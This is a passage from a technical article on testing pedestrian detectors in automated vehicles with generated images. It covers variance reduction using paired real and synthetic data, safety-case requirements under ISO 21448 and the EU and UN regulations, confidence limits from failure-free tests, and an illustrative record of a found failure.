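$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the real and generated results. In the table, ρ is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.33. The 100,000 generated images therefore reduce the variance by only 11%, which is worth about 125 additional real pedestrians. With a correlation of 0.9, the same images would make 1,000 pairs as informative as about 5,000 real pedestrians.

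Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applies it to model evaluation with a few human labels and many machine-made ones. The method's original form corresponds to a β of 1, which in the example would make the variance a third higher than ignoring the generated images, so estimating β from the pairs is important. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that the savings in real samples are roughly ρ², and finds that the formulas become less accurate with fewer than 20 labelled samples.

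#### What Sim2Val achieved

Luo and colleagues tested the method with a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. They estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle, using 138 pairs of real and simulated drives through intersections and 781 more simulated drives. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and using the simulator reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without it, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision.

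This is close to the best possible case because the simulator copies the recorded traffic, which largely determines the distance to other cars. Such a high correlation is therefore unlikely for missed pedestrians. At the other extreme, in a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation between its speed errors in simulation and reality was 0.07, and 400 additional simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%.

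The researchers then trained a small model to predict the robot's real error from the simulated error and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6% because training used up 50 of the 200 pairs.

#### Where the correction fails

The formula assumes that the pairs and the further generated images are random draws from the same conditions. Images from a search violate this assumption because the search selects them for their errors. If a tester put 10,000 of them into the formula, the bracket would mostly measure how intensive the search was. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest reweighting targeted samples according to how likely they were to be selected. This is feasible when a program draws parameters from a known distribution, but difficult for an evolutionary or gradient search. It is simpler to estimate the miss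 rate from a separate set of randomly generated images.

When failures are rare, the formula can understate the uncertainty in its estimate. If the true miss rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 real photos contain no misses. The estimated correlation and variance are then both zero, and the formula gives a miss rate of zero with no uncertainty. The method also estimates only an average, which can look good even when the detector does badly in one dangerous situation.

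For some conditions, the tester has no real photos. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes using earlier tasks to estimate the gap between real and synthetic results. A tester could measure the gap for rain, snow and night, and use the range of those gaps to widen the interval for a dust storm. This works only if the dust storm is exchangeable with the earlier conditions, meaning that there is no reason in advance to expect its gap to be larger or smaller than theirs. The filters' results ranged from 0.867 for snow to 0.349 for fog, which suggests that even familiar kinds of weather can differ widely.

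## What can the results of such a search support in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market, according to the law firm Sidley's guide to new UN rules, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Developers break this claim into smaller ones, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians at dusk", and support each with tests or analysis.

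### A generated failure is a hypothesis

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) puts a similar idea into law. Its definition of operational safety covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", with false or missed detection as the example.

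ISO 21448 links each functional insufficiency to triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn it into dangerous behaviour. In the pedestrian example, the insufficiency is the detector's weak response to low contrast. The triggering condition is a dark coat at dusk in moderate rain, and the dangerous behaviour is that the car doesn't brake.

The standard asks developers to look for such combinations, judge the risk, and change the system or restrict its use where the risk is too high. They also have to look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified. A generator search helps most with this task, because it can suggest conditions an engineer would not have thought of, such as the orange minivan in front of a snowy forest.

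If a detector misses a generated person in a dark coat at dusk, the generator may have caused the failure, so the safety case should list the dark coat at dusk as a suspected triggering condition until real data confirm it. The suspicion is enough to justify searching old recordings, staging the scene or lowering the car's speed as a precaution, but it doesn't show that the weakness exists on the road. If the developer retrains the detector and it then passes the generated test, the weakness may still be there, since the detector may only have learned to cope with the generator's flaws.

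Failing to detect a pedestrian does not always endanger them, because another sensor or a later frame may reveal them. Under UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, a single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazardous event. The safety case therefore has to trace the effects of a missed detection through the rest of the system.

Two other standards are relevant to the test images themselves. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles and treats a dataset as a product with its own requirements and checks. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, in which developers should justify their evidence, including simulation results. Neither sets a threshold above which generated images can replace photos. A tester who follows them has to state what the generated images are meant to cover, show that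 the labels are right and argue that the results hold for real images.

### What regulators require of virtual tests

The most detailed official rules are in Part 4 of Annex III to the 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes. They are in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated parking, and left Part 4 unchanged.

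UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Authorities have to check how the manufacturer chose its scenarios and its validation tool, and whether the tool covers those scenarios reasonably well. A generator that can't render headlights reflected in a wet road doesn't cover rainy nights, however many images it produces.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, under which authorities will approve vehicles. Regulation 185 takes effect six months after its formal notification on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026) unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so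 it is not yet in force in early December 2026.

The global technical regulation requires a safety case as well as virtual, track and real-world testing, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The site also reports that an amendment proposed in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. According to a European Commission note on Regulation 185 listed there, assessors may run confirmatory tests virtually, within the toolchain's scope and capability. GlobalAutoRegs listed the guidance document for the new rules as still under review in September.

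#### Can a learned generator pass?

Under the EU rules, the outcome of a credibility assessment defines the conditions in which a manufacturer may use a virtual tool as evidence. The table compares the main requirements with what a learned generator can offer.

| EU requirement | Can a learned generator meet it? |
|---|---|
| Store every version used for certification and trace each output to it | Yes, if the manufacturer holds the model's files |
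| Measure the variance of random models and be able to repeat a run exactly | Yes, with saved seeds, software and hardware settings |
| Identify the parameters that affect the output most | Mostly, though one setting may also change other things |
| Explore the parameters widely enough to find unrealistic behaviour | Partly, since no automatic check reliably recognises every bad image |
| Document the data used to validate the model and show that they cover its intended use | Only for conditions with enough real photos |
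| Show that the tool reproduces real results closely enough | Only for the detector and conditions actually compared |
| Work out how uncertainty in the tool affects the test results | Not yet for unfamiliar scenes |

The storage rule is hard to meet with image editors that run only on their provider's computers. A tester can save the images and the date, but if the provider changes or withdraws the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Downloaded models avoid this problem, but manufacturers must also explain why they trust products from outside their own team, and few can say what was in the huge collection of captioned images used to train a general diffusion model.

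Some requirements match checks that testers already have reason to run. The rules suggest estimating uncertainty by comparing different modelling approaches, which testers can do by using a second generator. The rules also list detection rate as a possible measure for comparing simulation with reality.

The manufacturer has to add a safety margin where uncertainty remains. For example, if the detector's confidence is up to 0.1 higher on generated images than on the paired real photos, the tester could require a confidence of 0.6 on generated images instead of 0.5. This works only if the gap stays about the same in the conditions being tested.

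The hardest requirement in the EU text is that the scenarios chosen for validation must be sufficient for the toolchain to perform "in the same manner" beyond them. A learned generator may draw rain correctly on a thousand familiar streets and still smear a pedestrian on a new one, whereas an equation for the path of light applies equally to familiar and new streets.

Oefinger and colleagues, who proposed the admissibility ladder for world models, argue that every existing procedure assumes a physics-based simulator. They add that the most recent document from a standards body mentions world models as an emerging technology but gives no criteria for accepting their results. The EU text is broader than this suggests. It defines a model as a description or representation of a system and is meant to cover many types of simulation, so the definition does not exclude a diffusion model. But the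 text's checks for rounding errors and for agreement with exact solutions were plainly written for equation-based models, and the appearance of a wet coat has no exact solution to check against.

### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

Suppose a search generates 100 images in random conditions and then 1,900 of pedestrians in dark coats at dusk in the rain, where the detector misses 40% of pedestrians. The search will find about 760 failures, or 38% of all images. If 0.3% of real encounters with pedestrians happen in those conditions, and the detector does equally badly there in reality, these misses add just 0.12 percentage points to its overall miss rate.

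Another 2,000 images of dark coats would add 800 failures, but these may all come from the same weakness and would reveal nothing new about the road. A safety case should therefore report the distinct conditions that a search found and how many images it tried. It should estimate the miss rate from a separate random sample, corrected with real pairs where they exist.

A drop in the number of failures found is also poor evidence that the detector has improved. If a search finds 760 failures before retraining and 50 afterwards, the detector may be better, or its failures may have shifted to conditions that the search samples less often.

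#### What an empty search shows

If the search finds nothing, the detector may be sound, or the search, the generator or the validator may have hidden a weakness.

Say an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the detector has a serious weakness at dusk. If it does, the generator has a 70% chance of being able to show it, and the search then has a 60% chance of finding it. The whole procedure would find the weakness 42% of the time. After an empty search, the probability that the weakness exists falls only to

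$$\frac{0.5\times0.58}{0.5\times0.58+0.5}\approx 37\%$$

A tester can partly measure how well a search finds failures by running it on an older detector with known weaknesses. If the search finds eight of ten, then finding none in the new detector is stronger evidence that it has few weaknesses than if the search had found only two. But this test only measures how well the search finds weaknesses like the known ones, which are probably easier to find than those nobody has noticed.

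### What 3,000 tests without a failure support

Random tests do allow a statement about the failure rate. If the detector fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. With 3,000 tests and no failure, the limit is 0.1%, or one miss in 1,000 pedestrians.

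The tests have to be independent random draws from the conditions in which the car will drive. If the tester makes 50 versions of each of 60 street photos, the 3,000 images may contain little more information than 60 tests, for which the limit is 5%. The tester must also fix the detector, the labels and the validity rules before seeing the results.

Even then, 0.1% applies only to generated images. A limit for real encounters needs two more numbers. Let c be the share of real encounters that resemble the valid generated images, and s the share of real misses in those encounters that would also show up as misses on the generated version. If the detector misses a fraction r of pedestrians in all other encounters, then

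$$p_{real}\le c\,\frac{3}{ns}+(1-c)\,r$$

In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, 40 of the 100 real misses also appeared on the generated images, so s was 0.4. The table shows how the limit changes for 3,000 tests.

| Assumption | Limit on the real miss rate |
|---|---|
| The images cover everything and show every real miss | 0.1% |
| They cover everything but show only 40% of real misses | 0.25% |
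| They also leave out 2% of encounters, in which the detector misses 10% of pedestrians | 0.45% |
| They leave out 2% of encounters, in which it misses every pedestrian | 2.2% |

These limits treat c, s and r as known, but the tester has to estimate them, which adds uncertainty. If the paired data contain only 20 real misses and eight of them also appear on the generated images, s could plausibly be as low as 0.19, which would raise the second limit from 0.25% to about 0.5%.

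More images reduce only the first term of the formula. At one second per image, a single graphics card could produce three million in about five weeks and bring the limit for generated images down to one in a million. But if 2% of encounters remain outside the generator's range and the detector misses 10% of pedestrians there, the real miss rate is still at least 0.2%. The money would then be much better spent on real tests of the missing conditions.

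### The record of a found failure

A complete record lets an assessor repeat the test and see why the team made its decision. This one continues the pedestrian example with made-up results.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Find a pedestrian 30 m ahead with a confidence and an IoU of at least 0.5 |
| System under test | Detector 4.2, front camera, with the exact model file and camera settings |
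| Source scene | Daytime photo 0817, confidence 0.90 |
| Generator | Diffusion editor 2.1, stored with its software, prompt and guidance scale |
| Parameters | Dusk, moderate rain, dark coat, no camera offset |
| Search | Bayesian optimisation, 400 images of this scene |
| Result | Confidence 0.42 with seed 1138, so a miss |
| Other seeds | Misses with 8 of 10 seeds, all listed |
| Validity check | Three outside assessors saw the pedestrian clearly; one of them redrew the box |
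| No-edit control | Confidence 0.88 on the daytime photo, and a change of at most 0.03 on ten real dusk photos |
| Second generator | A graphics simulator gave a confidence of 0.47 |
| Real confirmation at 30 m | On a wet track at dusk, with sprinklers and the same camera, the detector missed a dummy in a dark coat in 7 of 20 runs and one in a light coat in none of 20 |
| Real confirmation at 20 m | It missed the dummy in the dark coat in none of 20 runs |
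| Status | Confirmed triggering condition |
| Decision | Limit speed to 40 km/h in rain at dusk, collect real photos of dark coats, retrain and repeat the track test |

Of the no-edit control, the second generator and the track test, only the track test confirms the suspected failure. Without the comparison with the light coat, the dusk or the sprinklers alone might explain the seven misses. Those misses give a rate of 35% on this track, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 59%.

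The speed limit follows from the stopping distances. With half a second to react and braking at 4.9 m/s² on a wet road, a car needs about 27 m to stop from 50 km/h and 18 m from 40 km/h. If the detector finds the pedestrian only at 20 m, only the slower car can stop in time. The EU rules explicitly allow a lower maximum speed to keep a system safe in particular conditions.

Twenty runs without a miss still allow a miss rate of up to 14% at 20 m. The team should treat the speed limit as temporary and add more runs; 60 without a miss would lower the maximum plausible miss rate to about 5%. If the manufacturer changes cars already on the road because of a newly found, significant safety problem involving unreasonable risk, the EU rules require a report within one month.

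The team should keep the same kind of record for failures that prove spurious, marked "not confirmed". An assessor can learn far more about the generator from a file with 30 confirmed and 70 unconfirmed failures than from the 30 confirmed ones alone.

Before lifting the speed limit, the team has to test the retrained detector on scenes and seeds left out of training, and then test it on the track again, even if its confidence on seed 1138 has risen.
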